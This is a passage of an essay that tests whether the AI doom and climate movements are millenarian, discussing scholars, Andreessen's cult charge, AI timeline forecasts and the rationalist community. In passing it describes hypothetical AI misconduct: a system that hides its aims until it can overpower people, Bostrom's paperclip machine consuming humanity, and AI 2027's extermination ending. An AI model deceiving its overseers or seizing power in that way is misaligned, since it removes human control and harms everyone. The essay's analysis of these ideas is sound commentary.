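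The Basilisk is a poor guide to the AI doom movement, although it resembles the Christian hell more than anything else in the literature on AI does. It threatens people who fail to help build superintelligence with eternal suffering. Yudkowsky now argues that nobody should build superintelligence, and he warns of death rather than eternal suffering. Singler's other evidence of despair includes tweets about a 2018 video of a jumping robot, many of them jokes about the *Terminator* films. People who joke about killer robots don't necessarily expect the world to end, though she may be right that the jokes expressed anxiety.

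Singler argues that people become anxious when they perceive a mind where they don't expect one. That could explain the tweets, but it works less well for LessWrong, whose members had spent years discussing artificial minds and had good reason to expect them.

### Nine speakers and the Hebrew prophets

In a more recent article, *Prophetic memory*, Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) look further back than Revelation, to Jeremiah and Amos. They argue that leading figures in AI re-enact the habits of the Hebrew prophets without realising it. The three work in media studies, Old Testament scholarship and philosophy. Their nine examples are Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Elon Musk, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the investor Peter Thiel, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark.

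The article starts with people who were prominent in the international press in 2023, then follows leads back through the previous decade and forward into 2024. Its texts came from searches for material that combined AI with the apocalypse, doomsday scenarios or end times, and from intuitive picks that showed the rhetorical strategies it examines. This is a reasonable way to choose texts for close reading, and the article acknowledges that it is not a comprehensive survey. But it can't show that people in AI talk like prophets more than other people do, because a search for the word "apocalypse" mostly finds people discussing one. The article's remark that AI prophecy is an exclusively masculine affair has a similar problem, because it follows a list of nine men.

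Some of the parallels are good. Harari warns that AI might extinguish "the light of consciousness itself", and Lagerkvist and colleagues compare this to Jeremiah's vision of a ruined earth under heavens without light. They also quote Yudkowsky telling a journalist that humanity's remaining time looked "more like five years than 50 years". He added that it could be two years or ten.

But they also count much weaker material as prophetic speech, including phrases such as "we will see" and "it is going to happen." One of their main texts is a 2022 interview in which Altman answered a question about business opportunities by guessing that language models would seriously challenge Google's search engine. They concede that this may sound commonplace, but reply that the speaker makes the difference. By that rule, the same sentence would not be a prophecy if a market analyst said it.

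It is hard to find a statement that could have counted against their thesis. They count both warnings and promises as support, because the Hebrew prophets made both. Harari has said he is not a prophet, but they point out that Amos said the same. They acknowledge one difference, that nobody in AI claims to speak for a god, but then suggest that technical expertise is in a sense an external source of knowledge like the prophets'. None of the speakers connects himself to the biblical tradition either, but the thesis predicts this, because the memory it describes is implicit. Jones, who accepts religious influence only where a thinker explicitly mentions a religious source, would reject most of these cases.

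The article interprets the language of some famous people as prophetic, but it doesn't test that interpretation by reading forecasts from central bankers or epidemiologists in the same way. If those had sounded equally prophetic, the finding would be about forecasts in general. The article doesn't treat its interpretation as grounds for disbelief, and it closes by saying that the true AI prophets will be known only once their predictions come true.

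### Thelot's six stages

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, lists six stages that most millenarian scenarios contain and restates each one for AI. This scheme can at least be tested, since doom writers could fail to fit it. The essay also fairly summarizes their expectation that companies will build a system smarter than any human, which will get its way by deception, force or persuasion and destroy everyone. That story is much shorter than the six stages, and comparing it with each stage shows where the additional elements came from.

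1. Soiled state. Believers find the present world bad. In Thelot's AI version, human bodies are imperfect and human intelligence is under genetic pressure to decline. These are transhumanist complaints, and Yudkowsky shares at least the first. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, reports that his ambitions for humanity include perfect health and immortality. But his warning doesn't depend on them. Someone who loved the world exactly as it is would have just as much reason to fear its end.

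2. Prophecy. In the general scheme, this is a warning of cataclysm. For AI, Thelot substitutes a promise that technology will free people from their mortal bodies. Doom writers do give a warning, and The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* holds that the only question that matters about Yudkowsky and Soares's book is whether theirs is correct. Their warning would have fitted the general stage perfectly well, but Thelot uses the optimists' promise.

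3. Tribulation. A time of trials usually leaves only the worthy. For AI, Thelot names job losses and social upheaval. Many people who expect no extinction predict these too, and the doom argument works without them. Nor does unemployment pick out the worthy.

4. Existential risk. Here the fit is good. Thelot cites Bostrom's example of a machine that is told to make paperclips and uses up the Earth's resources, people included. The reasoning behind the example is that a capable system can pursue almost any goal better if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. In the religious scenarios, though, some people come through this stage.

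5. Divine or supernatural intervention. Thelot gives this part to the technologist who alone can solve alignment. That fits the middle of Yudkowsky's career, when, in the account given by Transformer's *Book Review*, he meant to save everyone from the machine he had first tried to build. By 2022 he no longer expected a rescue. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recounts a post from 1 April of that year, ostensibly a joke, in which he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" because humanity was obviously not going to solve the problem. He and Soares now want governments to stop the work. Thelot's general scheme would allow that, since it lets a change in regulation count as an intervention, but there is nothing supernatural about a treaty.

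6. Utopia. An aligned superintelligence brings abundance, settlements on other planets and digital life without end. Many doom writers agree that it could. According to Compact's *AI and the Myth of the Machine*, "doomers" and "boomers" disagree less about the promised land than about the chances of reaching it. Doom writers think that on the present course nobody will.

Thelot's soiled state, prophecy and utopia all rest on what AI optimists promise, and only the existential risk comes squarely from the doom writers. The larger problem is that Thelot makes the cataclysm a step towards paradise, calling it "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise". That is true of Revelation, where the destruction clears the way for the new world, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that if the destruction happens, paradise never will. The optimists hope to reach paradise without the destruction.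 Thelot has combined two rival forecasts into a millenarian story that neither side tells. The essay's closing question, about who gets to be saved, likewise concerns the people who hope to upload themselves.

Thelot concludes that the similarities between AI doom and millenarian religion make the warnings less important for policy and more interesting as a sign of repressed ancient anxieties. This wouldn't follow even if the two matched perfectly. The essay's only other support is an argument from past failures, based on a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse, and that argument needs its own defence.

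### Andreessen's cult charge

In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen used the comparison to millenarian religion as an accusation in an essay on the website of a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He argued that AI would improve nearly everything people care about and that developing it was a moral obligation, and he regarded the fear of it as a moral panic.

Andreessen's argument starts with the motives of people who support AI regulation. Economists who study reform movements distinguish "Baptists" from "bootleggers", after the two groups that gained from the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. The Baptists sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, and the bootleggers made money by selling it illegally. Andreessen thinks that AI regulation has both kinds of supporter and that the bootleggers generally win. His example is the banking reform that followed the 2008 financial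 crisis, which he says left the biggest banks bigger than before.

He then says, rightly, that impugning people's motives is not enough, and offers two arguments against the idea that AI will kill everyone. One is that the idea is a category error, because AI is mathematics and code, is not alive, and will no more develop a wish to kill than a toaster will. This misses the argument that doom writers make. In Bostrom's paperclip example, a machine that is neither alive nor malicious kills people because they are in the way of the goal its makers gave it.

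The other argument is about testability. Andreessen asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know the danger was getting close. He says the usual answer is that he can't prove the disaster won't happen. These are fair questions for any forecast, but people can believe an untestable forecast without being a cult, so he needs more than untestability to show that they are one.

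He also returns to motives, suggesting that some AI developers confess to building something terrible in order to claim credit for its importance. Others, he says, are paid to be afraid, and the rest belong to a cult, of which California has produced many, from the Peoples Temple to Heaven's Gate. To argue that this cult is millenarian, he quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and inserts the AI equivalents in square brackets.

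Andreessen's insertions change the meaning of the definition. Wikipedia refers to dramatic events that believers think are needed to change the world, but his examples are bans and air strikes on data centres, which are meant to prevent change. The "new, purified world" becomes a world with AI bans, which is roughly the world of a few years ago. The believers' reward is reduced to "at least" being acknowledged as right. A campaign against a motorway could be made to fit the definition in the same way, by treating the public inquiry as the final battle.

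Andreessen also has a financial interest, since his firm invests in AI companies and stands to lose if governments hold them back. Earlier in 2023 it had led a $150 million investment in Character.AI, a chatbot company. He writes that anyone who receives a salary or grants to foster AI panic is probably a bootlegger, and that reasoning applies equally to people who profit from AI enthusiasm. A financial interest doesn't refute anyone's arguments, whether Andreessen's or a salaried safety researcher's.

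Andreessen's own beliefs are arguably closer to the older millenarian pattern than those he attacks. Lagerkvist and colleagues include him among the optimists who say that AI will save the world. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay on the philosophies of Silicon Valley, argues that he and Yudkowsky can disagree so sharply only because they share several assumptions. Both think AI will matter more than almost anything else people have made, but only Andreessen expects it to turn out well.

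### Becker, and the accusations of 2026

The science writer Adam Becker agrees with Andreessen that AI doom is a fantasy but has almost the opposite view of whom it helps. He reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for The Atlantic in 2025, under the headline "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, a commentary by the religion scholar Russell Johnson, reports his main points. Becker argues that people who predict superintelligence will destroy humanity "serve the same interests" as people who think it will solve every problem, because both make the technology look enormously powerful. He also thinks the book shares technology executives' fantasy of an oversimplified technological salvation.

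Some evidence supports the first point. Transformer calls Yudkowsky's early warnings about the power of AI "intoxicating" as well as alarming, and mentions Greg Brockman, who went on to co-found OpenAI. Johnson adds the example of a Super Bowl advertisement for Amazon's Alexa+ in which the product kills the actor Chris Hemsworth several times. If Amazon thinks this will sell the product, fear of AI is not always bad for business. But a warning can be correct even if it helps the people it is aimed at, so Becker's point is about what the warnings lead to, not whether they are true. His point also fits poorly with the worldwide halt the authors want, which would be very bad for AI companies.

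Johnson extends the argument by citing *The AI Con*, in which the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna write that nearly all "AI Doomers" consider AI development a net good. That may be true of the executives who sign statements about extinction, but it isn't true of Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban. Johnson also compares Yudkowsky to the prophet Jonah, whose prediction of destruction made people more devoted. But in the Bible, the people of Nineveh believed Jonah, changed their ways and were spared, which is roughly what Yudkowsky is asking for.

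The second point, about salvation, is partly right. Yudkowsky does hope for immortality, and that hope is older than his fears. But someone can hope for immortality and predict doom without expecting salvation. In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, Becker's friend Karpf makes a more ordinary objection, that the book never properly defines intelligence. Karpf also jokes that the rationalist community around LessWrong "isn't exactly a cult, but it's not not a cult", but his objection about intelligence would be just as serious if the book's authors had no followers.

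The charge returned in force in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, quotes his warning that the people building AI sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade ends. Three days after he resigned, Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) placed him in a line of failed prophets with Greta Thunberg and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who in 1970 had predicted mass starvation. The article is a rare case of one critic making the charge against both the climate and AI movements.

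The editorial opens by shortening Coxon's words to "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade". This omits that he was reporting what his colleagues believe, although the full sentence appears a few lines later. Thunberg's quotation is also missing its source, since in 2018 she was passing on a report of a scientist's warning. Both omissions make a second-hand report sound like the speaker's own prophecy. Ehrlich, by contrast, was making his own prediction, which was wrong.

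In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) focuses more on the rationalists' conduct. His history of the movement has chapters called "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles", and it covers salvation stories, abusive experiments and race science. He asks whether people from this community deserve the public's trust on AI, which is a reasonable question even if one ignores the biblical chapter titles.

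Other critics blame the companies. Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, argues that the industry's talk of a rogue AI apocalypse conceals reactionary aims. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls AI doom a story that the industry has imposed. d’Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, contrasts the company's "pious claims" about averting an apocalypse with its trillion-dollar share offering. A company that warns of extinction while racing to build the technology invites suspicion. But this theory depends on the speaker having something to sell, so it is weaker as an explanation of what PauseAI volunteers say.

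### How much of this is about doom

Much of the writing that treats AI as a religion is about people who expect AI to save them. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, objects to the "cult-like" belief that an all-knowing machine will solve all of humanity's problems, which SpaceX used in its pitch to investors. Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, opens with Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036 and compares it to the biblical promise of swords beaten into ploughshares. Even the failed prediction that Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* holds against Yudkowsky was a hopeful one. In the early 2000s, he said that his own institute would probably build a superintelligence around 2008 or 2010.

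Scholars also write more about hope than doom. Geraci wrote almost entirely about hope. CDAMM's entry on AI devotes most of its discussion of beliefs to immortality, frozen bodies, genetic improvement and uploaded minds, and treats extinction as the pessimistic variant. Singler gave hope and doom equal attention. Only Lagerkvist and colleagues say that gloom now predominates, and they still rely heavily on Altman, who mostly promises good outcomes.

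The case for calling AI millenarian is therefore strongest for the optimists, and it applies to doom writers only as far as they share the optimists' hopes. Yudkowsky clearly does. For the wider movement there is very little evidence either way, because none of these scholars went to PauseAI or Stop AI meetings and asked people what they thought would happen, as Seagrave did with Extinction Rebellion.

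## Imminence and total change

Cohn's definition requires the great change to come "both soon and suddenly", which are separate conditions. An asteroid due in the year 2900 would be sudden but not soon, while the loss of a cliff already crumbling into the sea is soon but not sudden. The Millerites, followers of the American preacher William Miller, expected a change that was both. According to Breakthrough Journal, they thought Christ would return on 22 October 1844, and many forgave debts and left their fields unsown that year. Here "soon" means within the lifetimes of most people now living, and "suddenly" means too fast for people to adjust while it happens.

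### Warming by degrees

Climate change easily passes the test for "soon" because it has already started. Myles Allen (2019), a physicist and a lead author of the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, wrote in *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric* that "bad stuff is already happening and every half a degree of warming matters". In a later lecture, *A Just and Inclusive Net Zero*, Allen (2024) said that the impacts worsen faster with every tenth of a degree, and that at the current rate the world warms by that much in less than five years.

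Climate collapse mostly doesn't fit the millenarian expectation of sudden change. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, expect the impacts to be "intermittent, slow and gradual". There may be exceptions, because some scientists think warming could push the Earth past thresholds beyond which feedbacks would drive further change, or shut down the Atlantic current system that carries warm water north. Others find signs that the current is resilient, and even those who expect a collapse talk about decades, which is sudden for an ocean but long enough for several elections.

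Bendell (2018), in *Deep adaptation*, placed social collapse in the "near term". Bendell (2020), in *Deep Adaptation*, described a movement of people who think that societies in most parts of the world will probably or certainly collapse in the coming decades, or are already collapsing. That is soon, but Bendell means something slower than the word "collapse" suggests. World Literature Today's *Deep Adaptation, Climate Chaos, and Radical Hope* quotes his definition, "an uneven ending" of the industrial and consumer ways in which people get food, shelter, security and meaning. An uneven ending that may already have begun isn't sudden in Cohn's sense. Bendell departs from mainstream climate science mainly in his certainty about what warming will do to societies.

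His ideas reached Extinction Rebellion directly. Scientists' Warning's *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation* (2020), a hostile critique, notes that he wrote a chapter of the movement's handbook and often spoke on its behalf. But the movement's message can be less abrupt than its name suggests. The campaigner whom Skrimshire quotes as worrying about its millennialist tendencies summarises the message as a choice about "not whether it happens but how bad it will be". The campaigner meant this as a criticism, but a disaster that varies in severity is more like Allen's half degrees than Miller's October night.

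### How twelve years became a date for the end

In 1992 governments signed a United Nations convention to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, without saying how much warming was dangerous. Asayama and colleagues trace how a temperature limit, and then a date, came to define the danger. From the mid-1990s, negotiators increasingly treated 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures as the threshold, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 added 1.5 °C as a more ambitious goal. Scientists had also found that peak warming rises almost in a straight line with the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so each temperature limit implies a fixed "carbon budget". Finally, the limit was converted into the time left before the world reached it.

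According to Allen's figures, the best estimates in 2018 were that the world had warmed by about 1 °C and was warming by slightly more than 0.2 °C a decade, which would take it to 1.5 °C around 2040. If the warming so far was really 1.2 °C and the rate 0.25 °C a decade, the remaining 0.3 °C would take twelve years, until 2030. The IPCC gave a likely range of 2030 to 2052, and headline writers used 2030.

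The year 2030 also came from a different calculation. In scenarios with a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5 °C, emissions fell to around half their present level by 2030. The year was therefore both the earliest likely date for passing 1.5 °C and a milestone in efforts to stay below it. Protesters' slogans conflated the two. Allen complained that the slogans left unclear whether chaos would arrive after twelve years or people had twelve years to avert it, and he thought both readings misleading. The IPCC had not said that disaster would begin abruptly at 1.5 °C, and its scenarios required emissions cuts to begin at once. The eleven-year-old daughter of one of his colleagues had come home in tears after hearing that civilisation might not last long enough for her to have children.

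A deadline for action can pass uneventfully without having been wrong, unlike a predicted date for the end of the world. In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy warned in the journal Nature that if emissions kept rising after 2020, or even stayed level, the Paris goals would become "almost unattainable". Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) marked the end of those three years. The world carried on, as the seven had expected. Emissions dipped during the pandemic and then rose again. *The hard road back from overshoot* (2026), a feature in Nature Climate Change, describes temperatures moving beyond 1.5 °C, the stricter Paris goal, and discusses how to bring them back down. The warning therefore looks about right for that goal.

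Breakthrough Journal misses this difference when it jokes about Rajendra Pachauri, who said in 2007, as chairman of the IPCC, that the world had five years to act. The journal remarks that a United Nations report found seven more years of grace in 2018. But a missed deadline can just mean that a goal is lost or has become more expensive to reach. Allen calculates that each year without cuts leaves another 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for today's teenagers to remove, at £150 to £500 a tonne.

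Climate deadlines also move in response to what people do, whereas Konrad Schmid's followers could do nothing to change his date of 1369. Research institutes in Montreal and Berlin run online clocks that count down to when the carbon budget runs out. Lower emissions slow the countdown, net-zero emissions stop it, and taking carbon dioxide out of the air would reverse it.

Campaigners still bear some of the blame, since a countdown clock suggests that catastrophe will strike at zero. Asayama and colleagues fear that people will stop believing climate scientists when the deadline passes without one. They also attribute the rhetoric of emergency to millenarianism, because it compresses time and demands action before it is too late. That seems too quick, since people who call an ambulance speak with the same urgency without being millenarian.

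### When powerful AI arrives, and when it kills

The AI doom movement expects superintelligence to arrive and to cause a catastrophe, though not necessarily at the same time. Almost all published timelines are about the arrival. AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in April 2025, is unusual in dating both. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027. It exterminates humanity in 2030 in one of the two endings, and people survive in the other.

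The group has revised its forecasts repeatedly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made a bigger change and returned to 2027.

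The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, a level reached five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Three months before, even using their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4 per cent. The revision depends heavily on evidence that outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

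A broader group gives much longer timelines for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI scientists, economists and others, and of superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | AI that makes a company's human AI researchers unnecessary | 50% chance before 2029 |
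| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | The same | Likely in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050, with the middle half of the probability between 2039 and 2065 |
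| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

The different milestones don't explain the gap between the forecasts. Lifland and colleagues forecast the harder one, AI beating the top experts, but the date by which they give it roughly even odds is about two decades before the institute's panel expects AI to beat very good professionals.

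The panel may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured time horizons for METR. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that it has reached about a working week for recent models and doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The institute's experts also forecast a stricter horizon, for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, but a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress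 the most.

There is also contrary evidence. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's. If METR's trend continued for another year, the horizon would grow about tenfold, to roughly ten working weeks. That would change many jobs, but the trend does not predict when anyone will die.

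So nearly every forecast here puts powerful AI close enough to count as "soon", although 2050 is much further away than the following October, when the Millerites expected the end. Predicting catastrophe requires further premises, chiefly that the systems will pursue goals that conflict with human survival and that nobody will be able to stop them. Many people accept the dates but reject those premises. Among the institute's experts, 57.5 per cent expect AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who expects the worst, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that such rapid progress is "likely to cause everyone to die, but perhaps it goes well". He adds that the labs could stop or the estimates could be wrong.

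AI doom fits "suddenly" much better than climate collapse does. If AI systems can do AI research, each generation helps to build the next, and years of manageable change could be followed by months of change that people can't manage. A system that meant to overpower people would also have good reason to hide this until it could win, so there might be little warning. Some people in the movement worry instead that institutions will gradually hand over decisions to AI until people lose control, which would be no more sudden than the collapse Bendell predicts.

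### Ruin and perfection

Cohn's "total" also combines two conditions, that the change is complete and that it ends in perfection. The historian Christopher Lasch thought the second mattered more. In a passage that Breakthrough Journal quotes, he argued that the apocalyptic imagination was characterized less by doom than by the belief that humans would "finally achieve a state of perfection".

The climate damage that Allen describes meets neither condition. He doubts the world will warm by five degrees, and worries more about political breakdown as the injustices of climate change emerge between two and three degrees. Even slightly less warming would still be worthwhile at any of those temperatures. Writers who predict total ruin have to assume something more. Breakthrough Journal gives the example of Roy Scranton, who concluded that "we're fucked" after treating an outdated and unrealistically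 extreme emissions scenario as conservative.

Societal collapse is more far-reaching. Bendell's definition includes pleasure and identity as well as food and shelter, so very little of modern life would escape. But he expects these things to end unevenly, and the end of consumer society would not in itself create a perfect society. The political theorist Michael Hardt made a similar observation about activists at the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen. In Skrimshire's summary, Hardt objected that climate politics tended to imagine the end of the present age without the birth of a new world. Hardt was criticising the activists from the left, for not being revolutionary enough, so his objection is useful evidence against the charge that they were millenarians.

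Yudkowsky and Soares predict human extinction in the title of their book. No change could be more total for humans, but extinction is also the outcome furthest from what Cohn meant, because no human life would be left to perfect. Critics who call AI doom millenarian because it is so total apply the part of his criterion about total change and leave out the part about perfection. Permanent disempowerment is less clear-cut, since people might live comfortably under machines they could not overrule. The people who warn of it regard even a comfortable version as a terrible loss.

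### The approaching hurricane

Nobody would call forecasters millenarian for telling a coastal town that a hurricane will arrive on Thursday night and probably flatten it, even though this is sooner than any date in the AI forecasts and more sudden than almost anything in climate science. Nobody would call the residents millenarian either if they abandoned their homes and traveled together to higher ground, as the Taborites did, even if they had a deadline for action because the police were closing the only bridge at noon.

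A preacher might accept the whole forecast and tell his followers that the storm is coming to sweep away a corrupt town, and that those who wait with him on the hill will come down to a place without poverty or sickness. He and the forecasters agree about when the storm will arrive and how much it will destroy, but only he is a millenarian, because of what he believes it will bring.

Imminence therefore can't separate a millenarian movement from a justified alarm, even when combined with predicted devastation. A movement is millenarian only if its members also expect the upheaval to bring a perfected life that they will share as a group. An alarm without that expectation may still be unjustified, but the fault then lies in its evidence. AI doom writers have more to prove than a weather service does, because people have watched many hurricanes make landfall and nobody has observed a superintelligence.

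Skrimshire argues that many millenarians don't expect a sudden and violent end, but that they all oppose "the legitimacy of the present age". Extinction Rebellion meets this criterion fairly easily, and he doesn't intend that as an insult. He admires Gerrard Winstanley's Diggers, who occupied land during the upheavals of the English Civil War to make the earth "a common treasury for all". But the criterion also includes a resident who blames the hurricane damage on a corrupt council and wants the whole system of government replaced. The Diggers are millenarian because they believed that the end of money and class had begun on the land they were digging, as the first sign of the kingdom promised in Revelation.

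## The elect

Talmon described millenarian followers as people who know that the end is coming and who also survive it. Critics of the climate and AI movements usually have evidence for only part of that, because "the elect" can mean a group with special knowledge, a group with a special task or a group that will be saved. The Taborites in their five towns were all three, but a group can easily fit one meaning without fitting the others. A seismologist may know more than her neighbours about the next earthquake and still die in it, and a lifeboat crew has a special task, but that task is to save other people.

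### Open meetings and prepared villages

Extinction Rebellion makes little claim to special knowledge. Its members take most of their claims about the climate from published science, and their first demand is that governments tell everybody about it. Anyone who accepts the movement's ten principles may act in its name. It aims to mobilise 3.5 per cent of the population, a figure borrowed from research on successful non-violent campaigns. It also wants a citizens' assembly of ordinary people picked by lot to lead climate policy, which a group that thought only its members could see the truth would be unlikely to propose.

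Its members do have a special task, since they call themselves rebels and many court arrest. The task is less open than the invitation suggests, because an arrest does far less harm to a retired teacher than to someone with an insecure visa. But this difference comes from people's circumstances, and none of the movement's principles implies that those who don't block roads are unworthy.

Deep Adaptation groups draw a clearer line between insiders and outsiders. Anyone can read Bendell's 2018 paper, but it discusses denial at length. He suggests that people who work on sustainability avoid thinking about collapse because it is painful and would make their careers look pointless. That may well be true of some of them, but applied to everyone, the explanation lets believers treat any disagreement as a lack of courage. The Swedish collapsologists who dismissed hope as "hopium" did much the same.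 The groups' own task is comparatively modest. Members help one another cope and give up what they can't keep.

The idea of a saved group fits collapsology best. Servigne and Stevens favour small local communities that can feed themselves when long supply chains fail, and a village with a well and a potato field would probably outlast a block of flats. But the villagers would survive because they had food, whatever they believed. A neighbour who thought collapsology was nonsense and grew vegetables for pleasure would do just as well, whereas a sceptic in one of the Taborites' towns had no reason to expect God's protection. The villagers would also be much poorer than they are now, while Earth First!'s elect could look forward to a golden age.

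### The readers of the Sequences

The claim to special knowledge is much stronger on the AI side. Many people in the AI doom movement came to it through the rationalists, who gather around LessWrong, or through effective altruism, an overlapping community that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited time and money. The rationalists' founding text is the Sequences, a long series of blog posts that Yudkowsky wrote to teach readers to think better. The welcome message in LessWrong's *Open Thread Autumn 2025* (2025) recommends that newcomers start with a selection of these posts.

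In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, a 2025 article for the magazine Asterisk, Brennan writes that the Sequences implicitly promise readers they will learn an art of thinking that makes them brilliant and happy, and will join "the small elite shaping not only society but the entire future of humanity". Brennan, who is a rationalist, says this isn't true, and that newcomers find ordinary people whose mental techniques are mostly available from an introductory statistics course and a good therapy workbook.

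The promise includes a task as well as knowledge. Mike Blume was lonely, depressed and unemployed when he found the rationalists and moved into Benton House, their first group house. In the mornings he told himself that the "lightcone", rationalist jargon for the future of the observable universe, depended on his getting up and learning to program. Brennan reports that Blume now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities.

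The community is closely knit. Brennan's interviewees included former partners, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. But its wider membership is less concentrated geographically. Effective altruists from 61 countries answered Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*. Of these, 6.3 per cent lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, 5.6 per cent in London and 4.9 per cent in New York, so more than four in five lived elsewhere. In *EA Survey 2024*, London had the largest share of any city, just ahead of the Bay Area.

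These surveys count people but don't measure their influence. MIRI's offices and Lighthaven, a conference centre run by the organisation that hosts LessWrong, are in Berkeley, across the bay from the leading AI companies. The people who set the agenda therefore meet each other far more often than an ordinary member in Poland meets any of them. Film-making and finance cluster in much the same way. But people who all know each other may mistake their friends' agreement for independent evidence.

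### Yudkowsky's standing

Yudkowsky himself has made the strongest claim to special knowledge. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a 43-point list explaining why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, he writes that he worked out the dangers unprompted. He argues that reading the list can't make someone a core alignment researcher, because such a person could have written it unaided. Since nobody else had, he writes, humanity "still has only one gamepiece that can do that". He adds that funders can't tell good alignment work from bad without his close supervision, which he lacks the stamina to provide.

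On this account, very few people have the knowledge, and outsiders can't check who they are, which makes their position more like a prophet's than a scientist's. Like Bendell, he also attributes other people's failures to their character, writing that the AI safety field attracts people who choose problems on which they can appear to succeed.

But he describes his position as a disaster. He says he tried very hard to replace himself before his health declined, and that in a world likely to survive, half the people who went into string theory would have gone into alignment instead. He also writes that some of his analysis is certain to be wrong. A critic could reply that he is still claiming to be the only person who understands, even if he complains about it. Even so, few sect leaders have written that they want others to make them unnecessary.

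Yudkowsky's readers argue with him, and their behaviour matters more than his opinion of himself. Paul Christiano, another well-known alignment researcher, answered the list with a post called "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", which received 889 points in reader votes. Google DeepMind's alignment team published its own verdicts on his arguments. Brennan writes that Yudkowsky surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, has stayed out of efforts to build the community, and rarely asks his fans to do anything except read his fiction.

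Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a hostile New Statesman profile, gives more weight to Yudkowsky's influence. Peter Thiel gave MIRI early funding, and Sam Altman has suggested that Yudkowsky deserves the Nobel Peace Prize. They are odd disciples, though, since Altman runs a company that is trying to build what Yudkowsky wants nobody to build. Watkins also calls the rationalists and their offshoots "an often racist cult" in one line near the end, but doesn't explain what would make them a cult. Yudkowsky's reversal on building superintelligence also sets him apart from most religious leaders, who revise their doctrines but seldom announce that their organisation's founding project might have killed everyone.

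### Half a dozen small groups

Some people around the rationalist community have lived in groups that were much more like sects. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless, and interviewed ten people who had been associated with such groups. Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, built a metaphysical system on a role-playing game, and its leader had great control over members. Leverage Research began with a grand theory of psychology and ended with factions fighting one another through occult rituals. Brennan's interviewees from Leverage described research groups in which everyone was both victim and perpetrator, rather than blaming a single leader.

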